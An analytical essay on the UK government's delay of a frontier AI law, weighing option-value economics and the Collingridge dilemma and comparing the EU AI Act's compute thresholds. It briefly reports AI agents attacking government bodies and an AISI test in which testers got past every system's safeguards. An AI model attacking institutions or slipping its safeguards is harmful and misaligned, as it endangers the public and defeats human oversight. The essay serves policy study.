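# Was Postponing the UK's Frontier AI Law Prudent or Costly for Safety?

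## The promised bill and the arrangements that stand in its place

The United Kingdom has no law written specifically for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Labour Party promised one in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, won the election, and had still published no draft by 6 December 2026. That day, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that domestic legislation could not slow the most advanced AI (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away, Business Secretary says*). Critics believe the delay has left the public less safe than it could have been, while defenders believe an early law would have achieved little and might have driven developers away. Ministers never settled in public what the bill would contain, so anyone estimating any harm from the delay must first work out what it would probably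 have contained.

### The promise and the reported contents

Labour's manifesto committed the party to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) quote this pledge in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, their history of British AI policy, and read it as a modest step beyond the Conservative position, which had relied on voluntary commitments.

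The wording softened within weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) names bills in brackets after other pledges, such as the Employment Rights Bill, but names none after the sentence on AI. The programme held more than 35 bills, and Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) noted that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific law on AI. Strictly speaking, then, ministers had never scheduled the AI bill they postponed.

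The briefing notes accompanying the speech gave no indication of the bill's content either, as the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Labour politicians' statements around the election are better evidence. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman and later the Secretary of State, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their tests. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* described the same plan slightly differently, saying that Labour would keep the existing voluntary codes, give them legal force, and require developers to release their safety data.

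By September 2024, press reports had narrowed the promised bill to two measures, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) summarised. The bill would make the companies' existing safety commitments legally binding. It would also turn the AI Safety Institute, the government's model-testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), into an arm's-length body, which works at some distance from ministers. Under the first measure, a company that broke its commitments would have faced whatever penalty Parliament set, rather than only some damage to its reputation. The second would have given AISI its own legal existence but no authority over anyone.

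The question of who would enforce the duties remained open. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that had consulted industry, academics and civil society, opposed making AISI the regulator because it thought companies would then trust AISI less. It reported disagreement over whether to create a new regulator immediately or to give ministers interim powers and leave the regulator to a second bill. A year later, Ritchie and colleagues favoured a flexible regulator that would work from broad principles. The institute also warned that some voluntary commitments would be hard to turn into legal requirements. It wanted the Act to leave matters such as thresholds, model access and reporting formats largely to delegated decisions, which officials and expert bodies can revise without a new Act.

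Neither of the two reported items would by itself have required a company to get permission before releasing a model, which limits how much the delay can have harmed safety. The fair comparison is with a modest bill about testing, disclosure and promises already made, rather than a strict licensing regime.

### Frontier models and the countries that build them

These models are usually called "frontier" models. For the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023, the government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. A large language model that can write software, answer chemistry questions and plan a journey meets this definition if it matches the most advanced models, but a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins does not, however good it is.

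The definition is relative, which makes it awkward to use in legislation. A model at the frontier in 2024 may be unremarkable in 2026, and the Tony Blair Institute called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term that a bill would have to replace with something clearer. The idea is attractive because it covers so few companies. The computing power used for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year when the term came into common use in 2023, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and supporters of frontier regulation argued that governments could therefore regulate only a handful of risky models and leave most AI businesses alone.

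Few of that handful are British. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, observes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British jurisdiction. DeepMind is the nearest to an exception. Its founders set it up in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014. Money explains much of the pattern. After taking office, Kyle remarked that he was dealing with companies that outspent the entire British state on innovation.

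The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave further reasons in the autumn of 2026. He said Britain lacks the energy supply and data centres to develop a frontier language model, and that its copyright law makes doing so illegal. The copyright claim goes too far. Lawyers cited in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) explained that a developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and that one who copies without a licence risks a civil suit from the owner, which is different from a ban. They also pointed to the photograph agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Copyright law may well encourage companies to train their models abroad, but it does little to govern those models when they are offered as products in the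 UK.

A law can apply to AI models built in a country or to those sold there. Much product-safety law covers whatever is on sale in a country, wherever it was made. A British law could therefore still serve a purpose even though frontier developers are foreign, but it would be harder to enforce, especially against a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

### How the bill slipped

The government published no draft of the bill in 2024 or 2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been fear of losing investment from companies that can easily move between countries, particularly American ones. In October 2025 Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told MPs and peers that the consultation on the bill was rumoured to have slipped into the new year (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*,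 2025). Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and within days broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for the bill. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) described technology policy as scattered across government and reported that experts were divided over the change. In September the government still had no bill to announce.

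Birtwistle said in his evidence that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and he complained that such a narrow law would do nothing about systems such as ChatGPT, which people were already using. For frontier safety, however, that scope counts against the postponement, because a bill passed in 2025 would have been meant for the models of 2026.

### What applies in the meantime

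Since 2022, British policy has been to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Existing regulators apply the laws they already have on data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety. If a bank uses a model to help decide who gets a loan, the bank answers to the financial regulator for the result, while the company that trained the model has very few obligations to that regulator. DSIT, while it existed, insisted that AI was already regulated this way and that the framework could keep pace, as City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported.

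Birtwistle said the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He told the committee that very few rules apply to developing, adapting, hosting or selling a model, and that recruitment and much of the public sector have no regulator with AI in its remit. Funding is also limited. The Tony Blair Institute's paper put the money set aside to build existing regulators' AI skills at £10 million, compared with £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade. The sectoral approach has merit for ordinary harms from ordinary uses, since a medical regulator knows hospitals better than any AI authority would, but it was not designed to examine models before they are used.

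AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government converted it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the November summit, making it the first state body of its kind in the world. Its mandate was to evaluate advanced systems so as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Sunak had complained that only the developers were testing frontier models, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". The institute later replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, which Birtwistle thought narrowed its scope. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out a reorganisation that moved the institute and responsibility for AI strategy into that department, which supports the prime minister.

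None of these changes gave AISI any statutory power, so its staff test a model before release only when the developer agrees. The Commons committee praises the institute's work but says such cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. Even a developer that cooperates fully remains free to release a model after an unfavourable result.

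The companies' own pledges make up the rest of the arrangements. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier systems throughout their life, define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, explain how they would keep below it, and have a procedure ready in case they could not. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI. Each company sets its own risk threshold, and no court can enforce it. The bill would reportedly have made these commitments binding.

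### Three different things called delay

Ministers' statements in the last months of 2026 do not all describe the same policy. A government that *defers* a bill still means to legislate and expects to write a better law later. The Tony Blair Institute recommended something close to this in 2024, urging ministers not to rush and to get the details right, though it also asked for a clear timeline for any later bill. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who took a similar position in September 2026, saying that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be sufficient. Signs that the government is using the time, such as a consultation, a draft or a date, would vindicate a deferral.

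A government can also drop a bill instead of deferring it. Narayan came close to this in October, when he said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", and Reynolds came closer in December. The reasons they gave differ from reasons for delay. If a British law cannot restrain American companies in 2026, there is little reason to expect that it could in 2028, and further study would not change that. Anyone who defends the postponement on these grounds is defending abandonment, and has to show that the law would have been useless rather than premature.

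A government can also *replace* the bill with something smaller. In October 2026 ministers proposed adding AI powers to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals with the security of essential services. How to judge this approach depends on how much of the original bill's purpose the smaller powers serve. The ten gaps in the law that the Commons committee identified in November give some idea of what needs to be covered. Burnham's own position is hard to place under any of the three approaches. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that at the start of December he set out principles on human control, transparency, independent verification and the balance of benefit and risk, but made no commitment to new laws.

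Sunak made one argument for delay when he asked how a government could write sensible laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. Another is that the science of testing models is still young, and a third is that developers might respond to new legal duties in Britain by moving their investment elsewhere. Finally, a country that legislates second can learn from the mistakes of the first, a point Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton made as a witness to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

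The Commons committee, by contrast, holds that waiting is itself dangerous because frontier AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage its risks. Voluntary testing continues only while developers consent to it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that Ritchie and colleagues quote, added in 2024 that slowness lets other countries set the terms and leaves businesses unsure what rules to expect. The concern that rules will date quickly is weaker if the Act is short and the technical detail sits in secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act and can change faster than the Act itself. At least one developer, OpenAI, has asked for a law. By September 2026 it was backing binding UK requirements for the few organisations, including itself, that build the most capable models.

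## Theory: when waiting to legislate pays and when it does not

Sunak's doubt about writing sensible laws for something nobody fully understands has a respectable basis in economics. Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that are hard to reverse and arise before anyone knows the important facts. They found that the freedom to decide later has a value, called option value, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out. The best-known warning against waiting comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in 1980 that by the time people understand the harm a technology does, the technology may be very hard to control.

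### What a delay can be worth

Option value began as an argument for leaving land undeveloped. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examined development that permanently changes a natural environment. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of the model. A planner chooses in each of two periods whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, so the planner has a choice in the second period only if the land was preserved in the first. The planner does not yet know what the preserved land will be worth, but will find out at the start of the second period.

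Suppose, for example, that developed land will yield 60 in the second period, and preserved land will yield either 0 or 100 with equal chances. Preserved land yields 50 on average, so a planner who decides by averages expects to develop and earn 60. A planner who waits to learn what preserved land will yield can develop if the answer is 0 and preserve if it is 100. That planner earns 60 half the time and 100 the other half, an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value. It can never be negative, because a planner who waits can always ignore the new information and decide by averages.

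Robert Pindyck and Avinash Dixit built a similar theory for business. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that most investments are hard to undo and easy to delay, so a firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see how prices change before deciding. Similarly, companies spend money on staff and procedures to fit the definitions in an Act of Parliament, and they can't recover it if those definitions turn out to be poor. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on law and new technology, adds that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experiment.

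However, a positive option value does not settle whether to wait. If development would earn 30 in the first period, the planner who waits gives up 30 to gain 20 from learning. Fisher thought the environmental and business theories were formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, found that they measure different things. Arrow and Fisher's measure gives the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve the land, while Dixit and Pindyck's gives the net value of waiting. If first-period development would earn 15, learning is still worth 20, but waiting leaves the planner only 5 better off. Anyone who defends postponing the frontier AI bill needs the net figure, which subtracts the protection lost in the meantime.

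Fisher also stressed that postponement has value only if the decision maker learns by waiting. This condition is hard to apply to the bill, because one of the bill's purposes was to produce information. Labour had wanted companies to share their test results, and the Tony Blair Institute thought a narrow bill should aim to build regulators' capacity and advance the science of frontier risks. Postponing such a law in order to learn more also delays one way of learning. AISI's voluntary testing provides some of the missing information, but only as much as developers allow.

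### Irreversible laws and irreversible accidents

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, development was the irreversible act, and caution meant stopping it. Critics of the postponement can therefore use the same theory. Parliament can repeal a bad Act, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, or undo the deaths that some accidents cause.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. A government can pay $2 billion to end a source of pollution now, or wait ten years and then decide. Each ton of accumulated pollution costs society $20 a year now, and will cost either $10 or $30 a year after ten years, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours acting now by $0.5 billion. Once Pindyck includes the value of the option to wait, waiting is better by $87 million, because there is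 an even chance that the damage will turn out too low to justify the spending.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If 1% of the accumulated pollution disappears naturally each year, rather than the 2% Pindyck first assumed, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost when it cancels the policy after ten years. (If it can recover less than 62.5%, cancelling is never worthwhile.) Lasting damage from an AI accident would resemble pollution that disappears slowly, and a law that Parliament can easily amend would resemble a policy whose cost can be recovered, so both favour early action.

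One of Pindyck's findings gives ministers a stronger case for waiting. When he widened the range of possible costs to $0 and $40, keeping the average at $20, the advantage of waiting rose to $506 million. An early policy looks wasteful only if the harm turns out to be small, so waiting becomes more attractive when the lowest possible cost falls, and raising the highest makes no difference if the average stays the same. Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, which a minister might cite as a reason to wait. But pollution in the model builds up gradually, so the government can still usefully act in the tenth year, whereas a severe AI accident in the fourth year would have done its damage by then.

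Collingridge's argument is about how hard a technology is to control, rather than the damage it does. As Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can steer a technology early on but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it at scale and build it into social and economic life. So while ministers wait to learn about frontier models, businesses are coming to depend on them. A compulsory testing period before release would have inconvenienced a few developers in 2023. Once hospitals and banks plan around each new model, it inconveniences them too, and they may well join the developers in opposing it.

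*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew a similar lesson from the history of internet governance, warning that the opportunity to set up effective rules may not last. It called the most extreme predictions of risk uncertain, but said that inaction would be extremely harmful if they are right.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, rather than regulating everything early. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma often neglect this advice. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he recommended options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. He also advised continuing to monitor a technology after it had become established. On this view, how a frontier AI law is designed matters at least as much as when Parliament passes it.

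### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the British bill.

Suppose an early law has a 0.5 chance of being wrong in some important way, and that correcting it would cost £400 million. Suppose also that a two-year wait has a 0.6 chance of revealing the error before Parliament commits itself. The expected gain from waiting is:

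0.5 × £400 million × 0.6 = £120 million

Waiting also means two years without whatever protection the law would have given. Suppose the chance of a preventable AI disaster is 1% a year, and that the law would remove 10% of the expected loss. The expected cost of waiting is:

1% × 10% × loss from a disaster × 2 years = 0.2% of the loss

The better choice then depends on how bad the disaster would be and how easily Parliament could correct the law. In the last column of the table, a more adaptable law cuts the cost of correction from £400 million to £100 million, which reduces the gain from waiting to £30 million.

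| Loss from a disaster | Cost of waiting two years | Rigid law (waiting gains £120m) | Adaptable law (waiting gains £30m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 billion | £40 million | Wait | Legislate |
| £60 billion | £120 million | Evenly balanced | Legislate |
| £100 billion | £200 million | Legislate | Legislate |

With the adaptable law, the balance point falls from £60 billion to £15 billion.

The 10% is probably the most doubtful of these numbers. It may be too high for a bill that would mainly have enforced promises companies had already made. If the law removed only 2% of the expected loss, a rigid law would be worth passing early only if the disaster would cost more than £300 billion. Reynolds's position in December, as Corbett reported it, implies a share close to zero.

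Option value can justify a pause with an end date much more easily than an indefinite one. However long ministers wait, they can gain at most £200 million, the expected cost of an error that waiting is certain to reveal. But the cost of going without the law keeps rising, by £100 million a year if a disaster would cost £100 billion.

The calculation leaves out companies' compliance costs, which are a reason to wait. It also leaves out the uncertainty that a promised but unpublished bill creates for investors. Pindyck noted in a 1990 paper that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, and a firm deciding whether to build a laboratory in Britain has reason to wait until it knows the rules.

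### Rapid technical change

Both sides cite the speed of AI progress. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. Ministers infer that any law they write will soon be out of date, and their critics infer that each year of delay leaves more powerful models unregulated. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that the science minister, Lord Vallance, agreed in the House of Lords in July 2025 that the issue was urgent and "changing day by day", but said in the same answer that it would be very wrong to rush a bill.

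Climate economics offers a way to choose between these inferences by comparing how fast knowledge grows with how fast danger grows. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast-approaching tipping points favour early action.

The danger has grown quickly. Ritchie and colleagues calculated that the computation used to train the most capable models rose by a factor of 786 million between 2010 and May 2024. They cited studies that found that systems at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave laypeople slight help with a biological attack and experts none. OpenAI rated its later models o1 and o3 medium risk, its label for models that meaningfully help experts create known biological, chemical or nuclear threats.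 In July 2025, Ritchie and colleagues expected at least as much progress again before a British bill could pass, and developments in 2026 confirmed this. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute still described the cyber risk from frontier models as limited. By October 2026 Breese could cite reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

Knowledge of how to control the models has grown less evenly. In 2024 the institute listed model evaluation among the open technical problems. At a hearing in February 2026 the Labour MP Chi Onwurah mentioned an AISI report, published two months earlier, in which testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Ministers learned much more from that about how weak the protections were than about what a good law would require.

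Rapid change can make waiting more dangerous. In the worked example, if the yearly chance of a disaster doubles to 2% in the second year, the balance point for a rigid law falls from £60 billion to £40 billion. But rapid change also makes an early law more likely to be wrong. If the chance of the law being wrong rises from 0.5 to 0.7 as well, the balance point goes back up to £56 billion. Rapid change alone therefore does little to settle the choice. It favours legislating if the law can keep up, so much depends on whether Parliament can write such a law.

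### Laws designed to be changed

Narayan put the ministers' case at that February hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that "static forms of regulation" might not suit the direction AI was likely to take. He preferred to identify particular harms and close particular gaps, while AISI examined models before release. *Law Proofing the Future* supports part of this view, arguing that rules tailored to a technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent, and that old legal categories still work because an offence such as fraud does not depend on the tool used. However, laws of this kind mostly apply after the event. Narayan himself told the committee that most existing regimes check compliance once a product has been released.

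Supporters of a bill reply that an Act need not be static. A framework Act would contain only the lasting elements, such as a duty to assess severe risks and a power to demand evidence. Ministers would put the details into secondary legislation. A review date would oblige the government to report on whether the rules were working, and under an expiry clause they would lapse unless Parliament renewed them. The Tony Blair Institute also proposed that the government bring the bill into force in stages. Ritchie and colleagues suggested a compute threshold that moves by itself, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far. (Fixed thresholds have aged less well, as the European experience shows.)

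These devices would lower what Collingridge called the control cost, but not to zero, because a company cannot recover what it has spent complying with a rule that ministers later drop. Pindyck noticed another drawback of expiry clauses in his pollution model. Firms that expect a policy to lapse delay investing until they know whether it will. Waiting saves money if the policy was a mistake, but a developer that delayed its safety work for the same reason would weaken protection in the years when early legislation was meant to help.

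Ministers have already used an adaptable law for AI. Narayan told the committee that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, so the government had sought "permissive powers" in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. He presented this as a way to act quickly once a gap was found. It is hard to see why the same technique would suit chatbots but not frontier models, unless ministers doubt that a frontier law would do any good, which is a different objection.

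A more serious problem is that such powers weaken parliamentary scrutiny. MPs can amend a bill line by line, but they can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation, and some of it takes effect without a vote unless one House objects. If a bill leaves the thresholds and duties to ministers, Parliament has to vote on it before anyone can say what its effect will be. A later minister could then set the threshold so high that the law applied to no one, or extend the duties to small firms that MPs had meant to exempt.

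Collingridge would have shared some of this worry. He wanted decisions to be incremental and the people they affect to have a real say, and he distrusted arrangements in which officials and large firms settle matters between themselves. A handful of companies know far more about frontier models than any government department does, so detailed rules drafted out of public view could easily reflect those companies' preferences. Parliament can reduce the risk by defining in the Act which developers the rules may cover, and by requiring consultation and a vote in both Houses on major changes. These safeguards take time and make the law a little less adaptable, but it would probably still be much quicker to change than an Act with every number written into it.

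### Prudence and hindsight

Whether the postponement was prudent depends on what ministers knew or could have found out when they decided, not on how things turned out. In the worked example, if a disaster would cost £100 billion, waiting is the worse choice by £80 million. Yet at a 1% yearly risk, the chance of two years without a disaster is about 98%, so a minister who chose wrongly would nearly always appear to have been right. Likewise, the incidents of 2026 do not by themselves prove that ministers were wrong to wait in 2024.

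In the autumn of 2024, taking time over the bill was a defensible choice. The Tony Blair Institute judged that current models posed limited risks and did not justify a restrictive regime, and it said that nobody was sure how to evaluate more capable ones. But because future capabilities were so uncertain, it also called putting AISI on a statutory footing and making the companies' commitments binding "steps in the right direction". The Conservative government had already written in February 2024 that it expected every country would eventually want mandatory requirements for highly capable models.

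By the summer of 2025 the case for waiting was weaker. In June the California report had described the harm that inaction could cause, and in July Ritchie and colleagues concluded that frontier systems already appeared powerful enough to warrant their own regulation. That same month, a year after the King's Speech, Vallance spoke against rushing. The option to wait is valuable because it lets a government act on new information. If the government keeps waiting after receiving that information, it needs a new reason, and the fear of losing investment has nothing to do with learning more.

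A government that delays a law in order to learn more has to use the time to do so. In 2023 a Commons committee asked for an analysis of the gaps in the law on AI. When Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 whether the government had completed one, he said he had not seen a single review covering AI as a whole. He described the work on online safety and offered to ask the regulators outside his department what they had done.

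## Comparison with the EU: compute thresholds and the troubled start of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, two weeks after the King's Speech, so the EU has been trying out a law on advanced AI throughout Britain's delay. The Act puts duties on companies that develop general-purpose models, as the British bill would have done. It also regulates "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as recruitment and credit, which the British bill would not have covered.

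Supporters of waiting can draw two arguments from the EU's experience. First, the Act identifies the most advanced models by a fixed amount of computation, and technical progress may make that threshold meaningless. Second, the EU has had to postpone some of the Act's main provisions before they took effect.

### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act's strictest rules for models cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means a risk to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. Because nobody can measure such a risk before a model exists, the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion arithmetic operations). Lighter duties, mainly about documentation and copyright, begin at around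 10^23 FLOP.

American rules use a figure ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26, and California and New York later used the same number in their laws.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the EU uses a compute threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but one that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers plan their hardware before the main training run, so they usually know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing, whereas a test of the finished model's abilities would come months later.

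Crossing the compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model falls well short of the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model harmless, because it considers safeguards part of complying with the Act rather than grounds for exemption from it.

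For many language models, the guidelines give a simple way to estimate training computation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 63% of the EU threshold, so the presumption does not apply. If the developer trained the same model on 36 trillion tokens, the amount behind two of the small models in the Commission's own examples, the total would be 1.5 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply. A model of quite ordinary size can therefore land on either side, depending on how much text its developer uses.

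A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Under the assumptions in one of the Commission's examples, 10,000 modern chips running at half their top speed would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in about 23 days. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so a model with a reported total of 8 × 10^24 could actually be just over the threshold.

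### How quickly the number ages

Developers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that this requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would require only 10^25 about 27 months later.

The AI Act has been in force for 28 months. If the eight-month rate held throughout, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the Act began would take slightly less than 10^24 today, so a developer could reproduce it while staying well below the threshold.

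However, the rate may be too high for smaller developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older network design with the transformer and learned to balance model size against the amount of data. Both changes help more in large training runs than in small ones. A developer with modest hardware would then benefit less than average, and small models would catch up more slowly.

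*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale and looks for those that match an earlier model with less training compute. A regulator could use a measure like this to decide when a threshold needs to move. The argument doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Even if the compute needed to match a given capability halved every 16 months instead of every eight, it would fall tenfold in about four and a half years, less than the maximum life of a British Parliament.

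Thresholds also become outdated because training runs keep growing and more models exceed them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. Before the EU's duties had taken effect, its threshold already covered far more than the most advanced models.

A year later, *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Both counts rely on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, but the number of models trained above a threshold can't fall over time, so they must have used different lists. The three largest models on the later list were two of xAI's Grok models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The list had nothing from Google or Anthropic above 10^26, probably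 because outsiders lacked the figures to make an estimate. People outside the companies are therefore partly guessing which developers a compute threshold covers.

The threshold does more damage when it misses a dangerous model than when it catches a model that is no longer advanced. The duties do not apply to the dangerous model until someone notices it, while the developer of the outdated one has to do some paperwork and perhaps argue with the Commission.

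The Act's wording makes the second kind of error harder to correct. Like the British definition of frontier AI, it defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a new model that only matches the best of 2024 may not qualify. Yet if the 2024 model could help someone make a biological weapon, the new one could too, and more people can probably afford to train it.

### Computation after training, and distillation

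A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses while answering. Many recent models reason at length before replying, or try several solutions and choose one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 because its operator uses 10,000 times more computation on each answer. The first figure is a tenth of the EU threshold, and the second is 100 times the threshold.

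According to the same paper, however, gains from extra computation level off, and a model of GPT-4's standard could probably not make good use of 100,000 times more. Running a model this way for many users is also expensive. But someone planning a single serious attack needs only a few good answers, so the cost may not protect anyone in the cases that matter most.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing threshold rules and found none that imposed a duty based on the computation used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests fixing this by adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

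Extra training after the main run is a smaller problem for the EU because the Act counts fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) towards its threshold. It also counts the production of synthetic training data. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) observed that Biden's order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its 10^26 threshold.

Distillation leaves a wider gap. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent", and the student gains much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's total includes the computation used to generate private training text with the parent, but not the computation used to train the parent. A student with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training. It could therefore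 stay well below the EU threshold even if training its parent had taken 10^26 FLOP. New York's legislators planned to cover distilled models explicitly, then dropped the idea. CSIS thought naming one technique would not have helped for long, since developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

All these calculations depend on figures that developers supply. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check that reported computation was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant training run.

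### Keeping a threshold up to date

The EU's legislators expected the compute threshold to become outdated. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official online text, lets the Commission change the threshold and add tests of capability to keep up with the technology. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, roughly the EU's equivalent of British secondary legislation. On 27 July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25, although the EU had just amended other parts of the Act. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it at regular intervals. The Act has no formula or timetable for such changes, which makes it easy for the Commission to neglect them.

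The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The developer takes on extra duties as soon as the Commission informs it of the decision, and must wait six months before asking for the decision to be reconsidered. In principle this solves the distillation problem, but someone has to spot the model first, and the EU was slow to appoint the panel meant to do that. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the 60 members of the Scientific Panel on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties took effect.

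A law can also target companies instead of models. California and New York combine the 10^26 threshold with annual revenue of at least $500 million, which exempts small firms, including any with a dangerous model. A bill in Michigan has no FLOP threshold and would instead cover developers that spend more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on all their models over a year. A rule of this kind would cover a large company's cheap but capable model, and it would remain effective when algorithms improved. Parliament would need to adjust the amounts as prices changed, but it routinely does this in other legislation.

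Together these mechanisms address most of the concern that thresholds will become obsolete, and the Tony Blair Institute and Ritchie and colleagues had already recommended adjustable thresholds for Britain. Whatever the threshold, a regulator still needs enough staff and access to notice dangerous models that fall below it.

### The frontier rules in their first year

The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

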